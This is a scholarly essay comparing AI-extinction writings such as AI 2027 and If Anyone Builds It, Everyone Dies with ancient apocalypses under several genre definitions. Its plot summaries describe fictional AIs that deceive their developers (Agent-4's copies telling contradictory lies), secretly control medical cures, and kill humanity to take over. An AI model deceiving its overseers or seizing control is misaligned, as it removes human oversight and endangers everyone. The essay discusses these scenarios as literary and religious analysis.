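If any overwhelming force from outside everyday experience can count as the other world, the warnings about an asteroid and a virus both qualify. The asteroid fits better than AI in some respects. It comes from the heavens, it already exists, and it has a biblical precedent in Wormwood, the star that falls from the sky in Revelation 8 and poisons a third of the rivers. The virus belongs to a world that people can't see, and people once blamed viral diseases on demons. This reading is too broad, because it turns many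 warnings about natural or technological disasters into near-apocalypses.

Thelot's own template fits an asteroid film so easily that it can't show anything peculiarly religious about fear of AI. It runs through six stages, from a corrupt world and a prophecy to a rescue and a utopia. He illustrates the moment of greatest danger with an approaching asteroid, and the secular equivalent of divine intervention with scientists who work out how to divert it.

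A narrower substitution gives a different result.

| | Asteroid | Engineered virus | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists when the warning is given | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| People make it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pursues goals | No | No | Yes |
| Knows more than any human | No | No | Yes |

Only superintelligence has both of the last two properties, and both are needed. A terrorist who releases a virus pursues goals but is only human. A machine that could answer any question but had no goals could stand in for the angel who explains Daniel's dream, but hardly for a demon. Bensinger and colleagues rely on the same distinction when they say that conventional technology "isn't an intelligent adversary". In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport replies to Yudkowsky that AI "is not magic; it's a technology like any other". Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI would agree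 that AI is not magic, but they dispute that it is like any other technology, because other technologies don't make plans.

A superintelligence therefore qualifies because of its agency and superior intelligence, but these traits are not unique to AI. The Martians in H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898) have "intellects vast and cool and unsympathetic", and they watch humanity from another planet before invading. They also pass the narrower test, and do so better than a superintelligence, since within the story they already exist and live on another world. Yudkowsky's alien civilization would belong in the same category. So a superintelligence can substitute for an angel or demon only in the sense that any powerful alien mind can.

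This leaves the AI texts with substitutes for the beings and none for the world where the beings live.

| Text | Angels or demons | Another world that already exists |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Substitution (Consensus-1 and earlier AIs) | No match |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Substitution (Sable) | No match |
| "AGI Ruin" | Substitution (the first powerful AGI) | No match |
| One-sentence statement | No match | No match |
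| Coxon's thread | Weak substitution (systems with a "mind") | No match |

The statement doesn't include even a being that could count as supernatural. It lists AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and nothing in it implies that AI would have a mind. Coxon mentions the mind of a future system but hardly describes it. All five texts lack the spatial element as a whole, because the definition requires a supernatural world, and a single powerful creature in our world doesn't amount to one.

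## Whether an apocalypse can end in extinction without salvation

The remaining element of the 1979 definition is future salvation, which looks like the opposite of a warning that everyone will die. Collins says this salvation must be definitive and supernatural, and that it nearly always includes life after death. He also calls it the "positive counterpart" of judgment. An apocalypse can therefore include any amount of killing, as long as someone is saved.

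### Ancient books in which the world ends

At least one ancient apocalypse includes human extinction, but only temporarily. In chapter 7 of 4 Ezra, Uriel predicts that the Messiah will die at the end of his reign, along with everyone else who draws breath. For seven days the world will return to the silence that preceded creation, with nobody left in it. Then the earth will give up the dead and the judgment will begin.

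The Gnostic apocalypses are a harder case. Collins notes that even those that predict the destruction of the cosmos, such as the *Nature of the Archons*, do not predict its restoration. This was less of a loss for Gnostics than for other believers, since many of them thought that an ignorant lesser god had made the material world and trapped human spirits in it. These books condemn the ignorant, whereas other apocalypses usually condemn oppressors. People who have the saving knowledge are already saved, and remain so after death. So the definition requires some people to survive, but not the world.

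AI extinction writing is hard to read in this way because the writers' knowledge doesn't save them. They claim to understand something that most people don't, and if that understanding saved them, the earth's destruction would not matter to the definition. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "everyone, everywhere on Earth" will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, which includes the two of them as well as the people who ignored their warning. The reviewer in *Book Review* stresses that they mean this literally, and would add only "probably". In Yudkowsky and Soares's story about the AI called Sable, AI researchers do worse than average, because many of them are at a conference in San Francisco when the plague starts there.

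Seneca's *Consolation to Marcia*, which Collins also counts as containing an apocalypse, is probably the nearest ancient parallel. Seneca wrote it to comfort Marcia after her son's death, and he ends by imagining her dead father speaking to her from heaven. The father says that flood and fire will one day destroy everything on earth, and that even the blessed souls will then dissolve into the elements they came from. This afterlife is temporary, which is hard to reconcile with Collins's statement that the salvation is always definitive. Still, the passage offers comfort that the AI texts do not, because the son is happy in heaven until then and the universe begins again after the fire.

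### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

Both endings of *AI 2027* begin in October 2027, when a committee of company executives and government officials votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, an AI that some OpenBrain researchers suspect of working against them. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

After the vote to carry on, things go very well for more than two years. By the end of 2029 there are cures for most diseases, poverty has ended and the world is more stable than ever. To a reader who stopped there, this could seem like the happy ending. People mock those who warned about AI, because the disasters they predicted haven't happened. Some of them admit they were wrong. Others keep repeating their arguments, but even they often soften after long conversations with Agent-5, Agent-4's charming successor.

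In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone within hours. The people who warned about AI turn out to have been right, but they die too, and nobody survives to acknowledge it. In Daniel 12, by contrast, the wise shine like stars and their enemies wake to disgrace. Consensus-1 kills people for the land they live on, without distinguishing the engineers who built it from the protesters who tried to stop them. Only people who happened to be in bunkers or submarines live slightly longer, and drones soon find them.

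The brain scans that the robots store for possible revival in this ending resemble an afterlife. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a footnote: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." The second "arguably" is a joke, but there is real doubt about whether a perfect copy of your brain would be you, in which case most of humanity is in storage, or only somebody else with your memories, in which case everybody is dead. A shorter summary on *AI 2027*'s website describes the bioweapon as "killing all humans", without this qualification.

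Collins doesn't require bodily resurrection, so a revived copy of a person might count as the equivalent of a risen soul. But no one in the story is revived. By 2035 the scans are stored in a memory bank with the genomes of animals and plants, as relics of an earlier era, and whether they are ever revived depends on the machines' goals.

Cryonics, the practice of freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later, offers a hope of salvation that the scans in *AI 2027* do not. According to CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in a dictionary of apocalyptic and millenarian movements, a cryonics group froze its first person, the college professor James Bedford, in 1967, and by 2014 there were about 250 frozen people in the United States. They chose to be stored, and people who make this choice often expect to wake in a golden age of health and prosperity.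 The victims in *AI 2027* had no choice, and their killer keeps the archive. The scans are a weak substitute for an afterlife and no substitute for salvation, since an afterlife can also be hell.

### The "slowdown" ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Researchers then question the isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. They build a series of safer AIs, and by April 2028 they have a superintelligence, Safer-4, whose goals seem to be the ones its makers intended.

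What follows is closer to Revelation's new heaven and new earth than anything else in the five texts. Many diseases disappear, and so does poverty, even in developing countries. AIs organize a bloodless coup in China, which leads to democratic elections. People settle the solar system and prepare to travel beyond it. "A new age dawns", and most of it is "unimaginably amazing". AIs do most of the work, so they could also replace the supernatural means of salvation, if a superintelligence can stand in for an angel.

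But this new age isn't definitive. In a box headed "So who rules the future?", *AI 2027* says it is plausible that the committee in charge of the AIs hands power back to the public, and also plausible that it ends democracy and locks in its own rule indefinitely. Inequality rises steeply, and Manhattan apartments remain scarce. Disease becomes rarer, but the story never says that people stop dying, whereas Revelation 21 describes an end to death.

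Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the good outcome in this ending to luck, rude awakenings, intense technical effort and "virtuous people winning power struggles", not to superintelligence. They describe it as muddling through. They don't recommend this path, and they call its technical assumptions optimistic. The ending differs in this respect from Daniel 7, where the kingdom's arrival doesn't depend on luck.

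An ancient apocalypse describes a single future in which some people are destroyed and others are saved. The two endings of *AI 2027* don't combine into that pattern, because they are alternative futures for the same people, one with destruction and the other with something like salvation. They differ only because two committee members change their votes.

### Sable's victims and the hope of delay

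Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's story looks at first like the choosing of the saved. Sable wants to weaken humanity without losing the people who run its data centres. It realizes that a virus that lets it choose whom to save would be enough, and that it doesn't need one that picks its victims. The virus gives people up to a dozen kinds of cancer, and the cures depend on an AI that Sable secretly controls, so for a while Sable decides who lives.

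In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI saves people because they are useful, and only until robots can replace them. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population is dead. A year later the cancers are coming back, and a year after that the narrator addresses the reader directly, as someone whose AI doctor has just found cancer. John also addresses his readers directly, in the letters at the beginning of Revelation, but he promises a crown of life to those who stay faithful until death.

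Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns to rewrite itself and quickly becomes a superintelligence. It builds fusion reactors until the oceans boil, then turns the earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and interstellar probes. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining humans deliberately, but the heat or the loss of sunlight would kill them anyway.

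At the end of the story, a distant alien species that gave its own superintelligence the right goals finds its expansion blocked by galaxies that the machine from Earth has already taken. The aliens see what has gone to waste and wish that humans had never existed. This is the closest any of the five texts comes to a last judgment, because the aliens assess human history as a whole. But they can't punish or save anyone, and they make no exception for the people who tried to prevent this outcome.

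In a coda, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat that they invented the story's details. They offer only the ending, which has no salvation, as a real prediction. They predict that humanity has no chance against a superintelligence if companies and countries keep racing to build one.

The rest of the book is about avoiding that ending. Its last chapter is titled "Where There's Life, There's Hope". Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a review from an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, interprets the hope as being that people can delay superintelligence worldwide until someone can guarantee it will have the right goals, and describes this as too optimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they hope "to inspire individuals and countries to rise to the occasion" (quoted in Goodreads' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Quotes*).

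The chapter's title is an old proverb that fits the book's argument, in which hope lasts only as long as life does. In an apocalypse, hope outlasts life because the dead will wake. If the book's plan works, people will go on living and dying much as they do now. Salvation in Collins's sense takes people out of the ordinary human condition, which Yudkowsky and Soares are asking governments to preserve. The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement, who want to reduce a risk, and Coxon, who wants a temporary ban, are also trying to preserve it.

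This also changes what the reader is supposed to do. Collins thinks apocalypses help people choose their commitments "in the full knowledge of the nature of reality present and future". That choice affects what happens to them when the end comes, but it can't prevent the end. The AI writers want their readers to prevent it. The closest biblical model is the prophet Jonah, who announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days. The people repent and God spares the city. Jonah is furious that his prediction has failed, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably welcome the failure of theirs.

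The grades for the salvation element are as follows.

| Text | Future salvation | Personal afterlife |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, "race" ending | No match | Weak substitution (stored brain scans) |
| *AI 2027*, "slowdown" ending | Substitution (an age of abundance) | No match |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | No match | No match |
| "AGI Ruin" | No match | No match |
| One-sentence statement | No match | No match |
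| Coxon's thread | No match | No match |

### Names for an end with nothing after it

The German philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote about nuclear weapons during the Cold War, was one of several writers who tried to describe an end of the world that saves nobody. He called it an "apocalypse without a kingdom." Jews and Christians had expected the end to open the way to the kingdom of God. Later believers in progress expected a sort of kingdom without a catastrophe first. Anders thought the bomb threatened people with a catastrophe and no kingdom after it.

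His phrase suits the one-sentence statement, which puts AI next to nuclear war and mentions nothing beyond extinction, but it suits *AI 2027* less well. The "slowdown" ending is closer to a kingdom without a catastrophe. In the "race" ending, a kingdom does follow the catastrophe, but it belongs to the AIs, which go on to colonize the solar system. In the last line, "Earth-born civilization" has a glorious future, "but not with us". Nuclear war would leave no such successor to humanity.

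Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, draws a related contrast in *X-Risk* (2020), his history of how people came to think about human extinction. A religious apocalypse gives history a meaning because the end shows what everything was for, whereas extinction removes the only beings we know of who look for meaning. The brain scans in *AI 2027* illustrate the difference. They preserve an enormously detailed record of human life, but no human is left to read it. The machines might study it, but nothing in the story suggests they would care what it had meant to the people in it.

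In *Human Extinction* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that for many centuries most people in the Christian West could hardly conceive of human extinction, partly because they believed that each person has an immortal soul. If souls survive, the death of every human body would not end humanity. Christians also had an account of how history would end, in which people would still exist.

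4 Ezra, though Jewish and older than most of the period Torres has in mind, is a useful test of this idea. The book describes a world in which every human is dead, but it doesn't include the possibility that they might stay dead. This supports Torres's main point and suggests that apocalypse and extinction conflict in more than tone. Life after death, which nearly all apocalypses promise, makes permanent extinction impossible. The footnote about the scanned brains follows the same logic in a secular form, because if the copies count as people, humanity isn't quite extinct.

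Christianity Today's *The Myth of the Secular Apocalypse* (2016), an excerpt from a book by Robert Joustra and Alissa Wilkinson, quotes Elizabeth Rosen, who studies modern fiction, on what she calls the "neo-apocalyptic". Rosen thinks the traditional apocalyptic story is optimistic, because God has a plan and will put things right in the end. In the neo-apocalyptic story, God or some other force destroys everything in anger and renews nothing. These stories are cautionary tales about how humanity might die out, and their premise is that "no one deserves saving and that everyone should be punished".

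The first half of Rosen's description fits AI extinction writing almost perfectly, but the second half doesn't. Neither Consensus-1 nor Sable is angry. They kill people who are in the way, whether or not those people have done anything wrong, and neither story suggests that the dead deserved it. Reckless people build the machines in both stories, so someone could argue that humanity is being punished for its recklessness, but most of the dead had no say in the matter. Rosen also says that nothing comes after a neo-apocalyptic ending because there was "nothing worth saving", whereas Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book because they believe there is something worth saving.

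Joustra and Wilkinson prefer to call such works dystopias. They also argue that every secular apocalypse is really religious because it offers a grand narrative about the meaning of life, even if the narrative is that life has none. They say political ideologies and economic systems take on a similar religious significance for believers. If so, calling a work religious doesn't distinguish an apocalypse from a political ideology, and it doesn't give an extinction story the salvation it lacks.

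### Singler's new world

Beth Singler, a scholar of religion and AI, made the opposite claim in a debate that The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) reported at the end of November. In the reporter's paraphrase, talk about AI goes beyond destruction to imagine a new world emerging from it. The expectation that AI will break up existing institutions and build a different social order therefore has the structure of an apocalypse, in which a new era begins after the old world ends.

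This is partly right, because the two longest texts continue after the last human dies. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, rings of satellites circle the sun by 2035, and laboratories and particle colliders cover the earth. *AI 2027* calls this "Agent-4's version of utopia". Its inhabitants are engineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves", and they sit in something like offices all day, watching the results come in and approving of everything. Sable's successor also builds on a vast scale.

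But a new world is not necessarily salvation. The new Jerusalem is good news for John's readers because they hope to live in it. No reader of *AI 2027* can hope to live in Agent-4's utopia, except as a brain scan or as one of the engineered human-like creatures that the story compares to corgis. The story could count as an apocalypse for Agent-4, which gets everything it wanted and lasts indefinitely, but that would be a strange way to read a text written for humans.

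The statement and Coxon's thread don't support the claim at all, because they contain nothing about what happens after extinction. The "slowdown" ending has a new world, but no destruction comes before it.

Singler's other comparison, between the Rapture and the Singularity, has better support elsewhere. Some American Christians expect God to lift believers up to heaven at the end, and some technologists similarly hope to escape their bodies by uploading their minds or merging with AI. CDAMM gives the examples of Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that humans and computers will merge, possibly by 2045, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that meaningful events would move from the physical earth into cyberspace. The scholar Robert Geraci has called AI, as these two describe it, a legitimate heir to religious promises of salvation.

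These are real hopes of salvation, and some include immortality, but they aren't warnings about extinction. CDAMM puts both the hopes and the warnings under "technological millenarianism", which makes sense for a dictionary of movements, since the same technologies inspire both and the same people often discuss them. For a question about genre, though, grouping them is misleading. A reader can combine the new world in Kurzweil's books and the catastrophe in Yudkowsky's into one complete apocalypse only by ignoring that the two writers disagree about what will happen. The same problem arises with the investors whom, according to The Korea Daily, Singler criticized for treating regulation as an obstacle. They may well want AI to sweep away the old order, but the five texts are meant to slow AI down.

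### When the same people write both

Fear and hope are harder to separate when the same author writes about both. Bostrom wrote both *Letter from Utopia* and *Superintelligence*. Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project did something similar in July 2026, when it published *AI 2040*, a new scenario it introduces as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

In this scenario, called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the authors want the two countries to agree to a "verified slowdown". *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a page introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, says that still only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* calls the plan "a wish list, a positive vision".

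Wennerberg thinks Plan A and the extinction scenario are the same fantasy. In both, humanity has been heading towards one final event, and the only question is whether the machine god kills us or saves us. Wennerberg suspects that the forecasters enjoy this. The website also includes a Plan S, in which people don't build superintelligence. In that future people go to work and die, and San Francisco votes again on whether to open a stretch of coastal road to cars. Wennerberg points out that Plan S gets only a few short paragraphs.

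This argument has some merit, because Plan A leads up to a superintelligence in 2040, which a writer who wanted only to prevent extinction would not need. A believer in progress would also recognise the story's years of preparation before a great transformation. But the evidence about motives is weak. Wennerberg says the team rejects Plan S as unrealistic, whereas one author, replying to a critic under the announcement of *AI 2040*, called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The announcement is also subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of", which is more modest language than people usually use for paradise.

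The salvation in the hopeful scenario *AI 2040* doesn't change the grades for *AI 2027*, which lacks it. They are separate works about incompatible futures, published more than a year apart.

Even Plan A doesn't meet the definition. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a cautious decade in which the two countries try to keep "the whole thing reversible". Definitive salvation is irreversible, and Kokotajlo and colleagues want to put off anything irreversible for as long as they can. They don't show what superintelligence does when it finally comes. In the passage that Wennerberg quotes, "you" and your friends count down the hours with champagne at an End Of The World Party, then go to bed at sunrise because there is still no news.

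## Other scholarly definitions and the verdicts they give

None of the AI texts tested here literally matches any of the six elements in the 1979 definition. The two endings of *AI 2027* have separate rows in the table because they differ on salvation.

| Text | Revelation | Narrative framework | Otherworldly mediator | Human recipient | Future salvation | Another world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
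| *AI 2027*, "race" ending | No match | Substitution | No match | No match | No match | No match |
| *AI 2027*, "slowdown" ending | No match | Substitution | No match | No match | Substitution | No match |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | No match | No match | No match | No match | No match | No match |
| "AGI Ruin" | No match | No match | No match | No match | No match | No match |
| One-sentence statement | No match | No match | No match | No match | No match | No match |
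| Coxon's thread | Substitution | Substitution | Substitution | Substitution | No match | No match |

For revelation, only Coxon gets a substitution, since only he passes on something that other people had kept private.

His thread also has the most substitutions overall, but few readers would pick it as the text most like Daniel. It has no sequence of events and no description of the end. All four substitutions come from one fact, that he heard something from his colleagues, so they hardly count as separate resemblances.

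Scholars have proposed other definitions, some stricter than the 1979 one and some much looser, so a text that fails one might pass another.

### Purpose and divine authority

The 1979 group left purpose out of its definition. David Hellholm proposed adding that an apocalypse is for a group in crisis and exhorts or consoles the group by divine authority. In 1986, a second *Semeia* volume on the subject, edited by Adela Yarbro Collins, included a compromise. The passage, quoted by the Bible software company Logos, credits Hellholm and another scholar, David Aune. According to the new clause, which the Jesuit biblical scholar Felix Just prints beneath the original definition, an apocalypse is meant to make readers see their own situation against the background of the future and the supernatural world, and to change how they think and act through God's authority.

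The AI texts fit about half of this definition. They all interpret the present in light of a possible future, and nearly all are meant to change what people do. Coxon addresses researchers, Yudkowsky and Soares address governments and the public, and the statement's signatories ask that reducing the risk be a global priority. Kokotajlo and colleagues are a partial exception because they aimed for accuracy, though they presumably hope the scenario will change how people think.

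None of these writers claims divine authority. The closest substitute is the list of people who signed the one-sentence statement. Someone who knows the field equally well can disagree with them, whereas anyone in the story of Daniel who rejected the angel's message would be rejecting God's.

The 1986 addition could not have changed the verdict, because it only adds a requirement to the 1979 definition, and any text that fails the shorter version also fails the longer one. The addition is still useful because it covers purpose, where the AI writers are closest to the ancient authors. That resemblance doesn't mean much, however, since a doctor who writes a leaflet about smoking also interprets present habits in light of the future and tries to change them.

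DiTommaso and Goff think critics were wrong to demand a purpose, because they see no reason why a genre must be tied to one purpose or one social setting. Among other examples, they cite the historian Norman Cohn, who argued in 1957 that economic upheaval in late medieval Europe led the poor to expect a sudden overturning of society. Medievalists replied that people with a secure place in society had written many of the period's apocalyptic texts. The AI texts would also fit poorly with a definition that required a group in crisis, at least if "crisis" means hardship or persecution. Kokotajlo and Coxon had jobs at leading AI companies, and executives signed the statement.

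### Heavenly mysteries

In *The Open Heaven* (1982), the New Testament scholar Christopher Rowland defined "apocalyptic" as the revelation of heavenly mysteries. These mysteries often concern the end of the world, but they do not have to. His definition also does not require an angel, because a seer may see the mysteries for himself.

In an essay for DiTommaso and Goff's collection, Rowland says he came to the apocalypses through Jewish mysticism, especially traditions about the prophet Ezekiel's vision of the throne-chariot. He finds the essence of the matter in Ezekiel's opening words, "The heavens were opened and I saw visions of God".

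The contents of the ancient books are a good reason to take this view. Michael Stone pointed out in 1976 that the apocalypses attributed to Enoch reveal the movements of the stars, the places where the winds come from and the workings of nature. Scholars had neglected this material because they treated Daniel and Revelation as the standard examples. For a long time they had little choice, because Europeans did not know 1 Enoch until a Scottish explorer brought copies back from Ethiopia in 1773, according to Word&Way's *Apocalypticism as a Worldview in Ancient Judaism*.

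Rowland finds it strange that the German scholar Friedrich Lücke still used *Apokalyptik* for a set of beliefs about the end in his 1832 survey of the literature, even though he knew of 1 Enoch. About a decade earlier, the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge had used "apocalyptic" in a sense closer to Rowland's when he called William Blake an "apo-, or rather ana-, calyptic Poet, and Painter". Rowland takes this to mean that Blake could see things hidden from other artists and help his audience see them too.

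Rowland's definition has fewer requirements, but it is no easier for AI texts to meet. It drops the end of history, the subject these texts most obviously share with Revelation, and keeps the heavenly disclosure that they lack. His definition therefore includes a vision of God's throne that never mentions the future and excludes even a perfectly accurate forecast of human extinction.

In his own chapter of the collection, DiTommaso objects that Rowland's definition is far too broad. Heavenly revelation also occurs in the books of the prophets and in the story of Pharaoh's dreams in Genesis, and outside the Bible at Delphi and at the Nechung oracle in Tibet. The objection is strong, yet even this broad definition excludes all five AI texts.

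These works still wouldn't meet Rowland's definition if a defender treated the inside of an AI model as the hidden realm and the researchers who study it as its seers. The definition requires someone to reveal the mystery, and these writers mostly complain that nobody has seen inside a model. Yudkowsky and Soares call a model's numbers inscrutable, and Coxon warns against training a superintelligent system whose mind nobody understands.

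Rowland also borrows a distinction between accessible and hidden wisdom from John Ashton, another New Testament scholar. Accessible wisdom, such as the law of Moses, is open to anyone who studies it, while hidden wisdom comes only through a special revelation. The community behind the Dead Sea Scrolls valued both. Its members studied the law closely and believed that God had explained all the mysteries in the prophets' words to their founder, the Teacher of Righteousness. Graphs of computing power and arguments about training methods are accessible wisdom. The information Coxon reports from private conversations is harder to obtain, but only because his colleagues had not spoken publicly.

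### Form, time and space together

Benjamin Reynolds complained in 2024 that scholars overuse the word "apocalyptic". He agrees with Rowland that they pay too much attention to the end of the world, but he keeps it in the definition. The 1979 definition, as he reads it, combines a form (a story in which heavenly beings deliver a revelation), a claim about time and a claim about space. He wants scholars to use the adjective only when all three are present.

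In his view, the preoccupation with the end leads scholars to overuse the word and to exclude texts such as Jubilees and the Gospel of John, which have the revelatory form and plenty of heavenly content but less about the end. Rowland's essay helps explain why John's Gospel would be considered at all. The Gospel's Jesus resembles a visionary prophet who has seen God and reports what he saw and heard, but he goes further than any prophet by telling his disciples that whoever has seen him has seen the Father.

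Reynolds's rule clearly excludes the AI texts, and they are good examples of the overuse he complains about. They have no supernatural world and no revelatory story, except a weak one in Coxon's thread. Their only real claim to the genre is their treatment of time, and even that is incomplete in most of them, since they describe an end with no salvation after it.

His rule also makes the Gospel of John, in which the world goes on, closer to being apocalyptic than a story in which a machine kills nearly everyone. Most people would find that absurd, and Rowland's essay describes the usage that makes it sound wrong. On 12 September 2001, a newspaper printed the word "APOCALYPSE" over a picture of Manhattan in flames, and no reader needed an explanation. He accepts that usage has priority in deciding what words mean, but asks people not to forget where this one came from.

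### Definitions based on belief

The AI texts should be most likely to count as apocalyptic under definitions based on belief, because an author can express an apocalyptic outlook without including an angel or a vision. CDAMM's *Apocalypticism* notes that scholars regularly describe early Christianity as an apocalyptic movement, whether or not any Christian had written an apocalypse before Revelation.

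First Things quotes Rowland's summary of what people usually mean by apocalyptic eschatology: a doctrine of two ages, pessimism about the present, supernatural intervention as the only basis for redemption, and an urgent expectation that a new age is about to begin. Rowland does not consider this view essential to the apocalypses.

The AI texts share this urgency, and Coxon reports that people in the industry fear extinction by the end of the decade. Superintelligence could also serve as the boundary between the two ages, at least in *AI 2027*. The texts lack supernatural redemption, since these writers look to governments, companies and researchers for help.

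Pessimism is less straightforward. A believer in the two ages thinks the present age is corrupt and has to pass away, so its indefinite continuation would be a disaster. The AI writers are pessimistic about where the present is heading, but they want ordinary history to continue.

Collins describes apocalyptic eschatology differently, according to First Things. He holds that all apocalypses look beyond this life or this history for retribution, though not all predict an imminent end of the world. The AI texts fit this account less well because they lack the final reckoning it requires, and the imminent end they do describe isn't essential to it.

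DiTommaso defends the importance of the end against Rowland, arguing that every apocalyptic text has an "eschatological horizon", even when its subject seems to be something else. His hardest case is the Astronomical Book, a part of 1 Enoch that is mostly about the sun, the phases of the moon and a 364-day calendar. According to its first verse, this astronomical order will last until God makes a new creation. Later the angel Uriel explains that evil has corrupted the order, so a new creation is necessary. DiTommaso concludes that the astronomy belongs to a larger account of how the world went wrong and how God will put it right.

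He treats this outlook as a worldview that authors can express in any literary form. The Hodayot, thanksgiving hymns from the Dead Sea Scrolls, are not an apocalypse, but their authors see a world divided by a conflict between good and evil and believe that members of their community already have a place among the angels. Justice is central to this worldview. In the *Apocalypse of Paul*, a Christian tour of heaven and hell from the late fourth century, a damned soul begs for mercy and God asks whether it showed any in life.

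*Apocalypticism as a Worldview in Ancient Judaism and Christianity* (2020) defines apocalypticism more briefly, as expressing the sense that transcendent powers govern the world and that human destiny goes beyond the present order.

*AI 2027* has a horizon of this sort, because every event in the story matters for what it contributes to the endings, but it lacks the rest of the worldview. Consensus-1 is dangerous but isn't the evil side in a cosmic war, and its victims' conduct doesn't affect what happens to them. In the "race" ending, human destiny doesn't go beyond the present order, except perhaps in the stored brain scans.

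In *AI 2027*, the future depends on how two members of a committee vote, and an apocalyptic author would not let a human vote decide the outcome. The best reply is that a power greater than any individual does govern the story's world: competition between companies and between the United States and China. Competition does constrain the characters, who can all see the danger but don't feel able to stop first. But it still consists of human decisions.

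The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology has one of the most permissive definitions. It treats apocalypticism as a set of beliefs about the end times that can occur in any culture, and gives three characteristics:

- historical determinism
- a conviction that the present age faces an imminent crisis
- belief in the judgment of evil and the triumph of good

The AI texts clearly have only the imminent crisis. The triumph of good is missing from all of them, except perhaps the "slowdown" ending. They are also closer to rejecting determinism than accepting it. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional, and the book is an attempt to stop the condition from being met. "AGI Ruin" is gloomier, but Yudkowsky's prediction there also assumes that researchers continue as they are.

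Belief-based definitions, including the one Robert Geraci uses for AI, are therefore a better fit for people who expect machines to save them than for people who expect machines to kill them.

### Robins, ostriches and bachelors

All these definitions list conditions that a text must meet. Carol Newsom, a scholar of the Hebrew Bible, doubts that people recognize genres in this way. In *Spying Out the Land*, an essay first published in 2005, Newsom (2024) admires the 1979 project but questions its grids, which plot texts against features. She quotes the literary theorist Alastair Fowler, who objected that such schemes treat genres as pigeonholes when they are more like pigeons. Genres are not fixed, because each new work changes them a little.

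One alternative comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who found no single feature common to board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. Newsom sees the appeal of applying this to genres, but points out a serious problem. If one text has features *a*, *b* and *c*, the next has *b*, *c* and *d*, and the next has *c*, *d* and *e*, each resembles its neighbour, but a fourth text with *d*, *e* and *f* has nothing in common with the first. She quotes the linguist John Swales, who warned that family resemblance theory "can make anything resemble anything".

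Definitions of apocalyptic writing risk becoming too broad when applied to modern warnings about the future. In *The Prophet and the Algorithm*, Minakov finds the same "apocalyptic syntax" in AI researchers who discuss existential risk, a Texan preacher who invokes the final judgment, and climate scientists who show graphs of tipping points. All three talk about a moment after which there is no going back, but so does a surgeon explaining why an operation can't wait. If that feature is enough to make a warning apocalyptic, the category includes nearly every urgent warning.

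Newsom prefers prototype theory, which holds that people organize a category around its clearest examples. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found in experiments in the 1970s that people treat robins and sparrows as typical birds, and ostriches and penguins as untypical ones. An ostrich is still a bird, but it is further from the centre of the category. For apocalypses, the clearest examples are the works on every scholar's list, such as Daniel and Revelation. Wright's *Joining the Club* (2010) recommends the same theory for early Jewish texts in general.

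Prototype theory considers the background against which a category makes sense, as well as how many features a text shares with typical examples. Newsom illustrates this with the word "bachelor", which dictionaries define as an unmarried adult man. The Pope and Tarzan both fit that definition, but hardly anyone would call either of them a bachelor. The word applies to men who live a typical life, in which a boy grows up and then either marries or doesn't, and neither of them lives that life.

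A genre likewise depends on how its features relate to each other. Newsom finds the necessary pattern in Collins's account of transcendence, in which the angel, the heavenly world and the final salvation all point to a reality beyond this one. An apocalypse can therefore lack a very common feature and still be easy to recognize. Revelation, for instance, was not written under a false name, but it has the rest of the pattern.

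The events of *AI 2027* are also closely related, but differently, because each one causes the next within ordinary history and nothing has to come from outside. Companies are racing, so they build AI faster than they can understand it. The AI ends up with goals that nobody chose, and it kills people because they are in its way. The catastrophe looks the same as in a typical apocalypse but belongs to a different kind of story, a little like the way the Pope is unmarried but is not a typical bachelor.

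Compared with Daniel and Revelation, all the AI texts are far from typical apocalypses. *AI 2027* is probably the closest because it tells a story that leads to the end of an age, and the one-sentence statement is the furthest away. But the result depends on the choice of prototype. For someone whose clearest example is a disaster film or a burning city, *AI 2027* is a typical apocalypse. The ancient apocalypse 3 Baruch is then atypical, because in it a man tours the heavens and the world does not end.

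Newsom also discusses the more relaxed position of the literary theorist Adena Rosmarin, for whom a genre is a deliberate mistake: a critic treats two different things as if they were the same in order to notice something new. A critic could then read *AI 2027* as an apocalypse without claiming that it is one. The reading might well be worth trying, since a reader who expects an angel will notice that the story has no source of knowledge beyond its authors. But it would not show what Kokotajlo and colleagues were trying to write. Newsom thinks the 1979 group wanted to know what the ancient authors were trying to write, and to recover their unspoken assumptions about how to compose an apocalypse.

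Collins accepted part of this criticism. In *The Genre Apocalypse Reconsidered* (2016), he conceded that genres have fuzzy edges. Some works fit his definition but are atypical, and others don't fit it but still have much in common with the genre. He welcomed prototype theory as a less rigid kind of classification but rejected family resemblance as too indeterminate.

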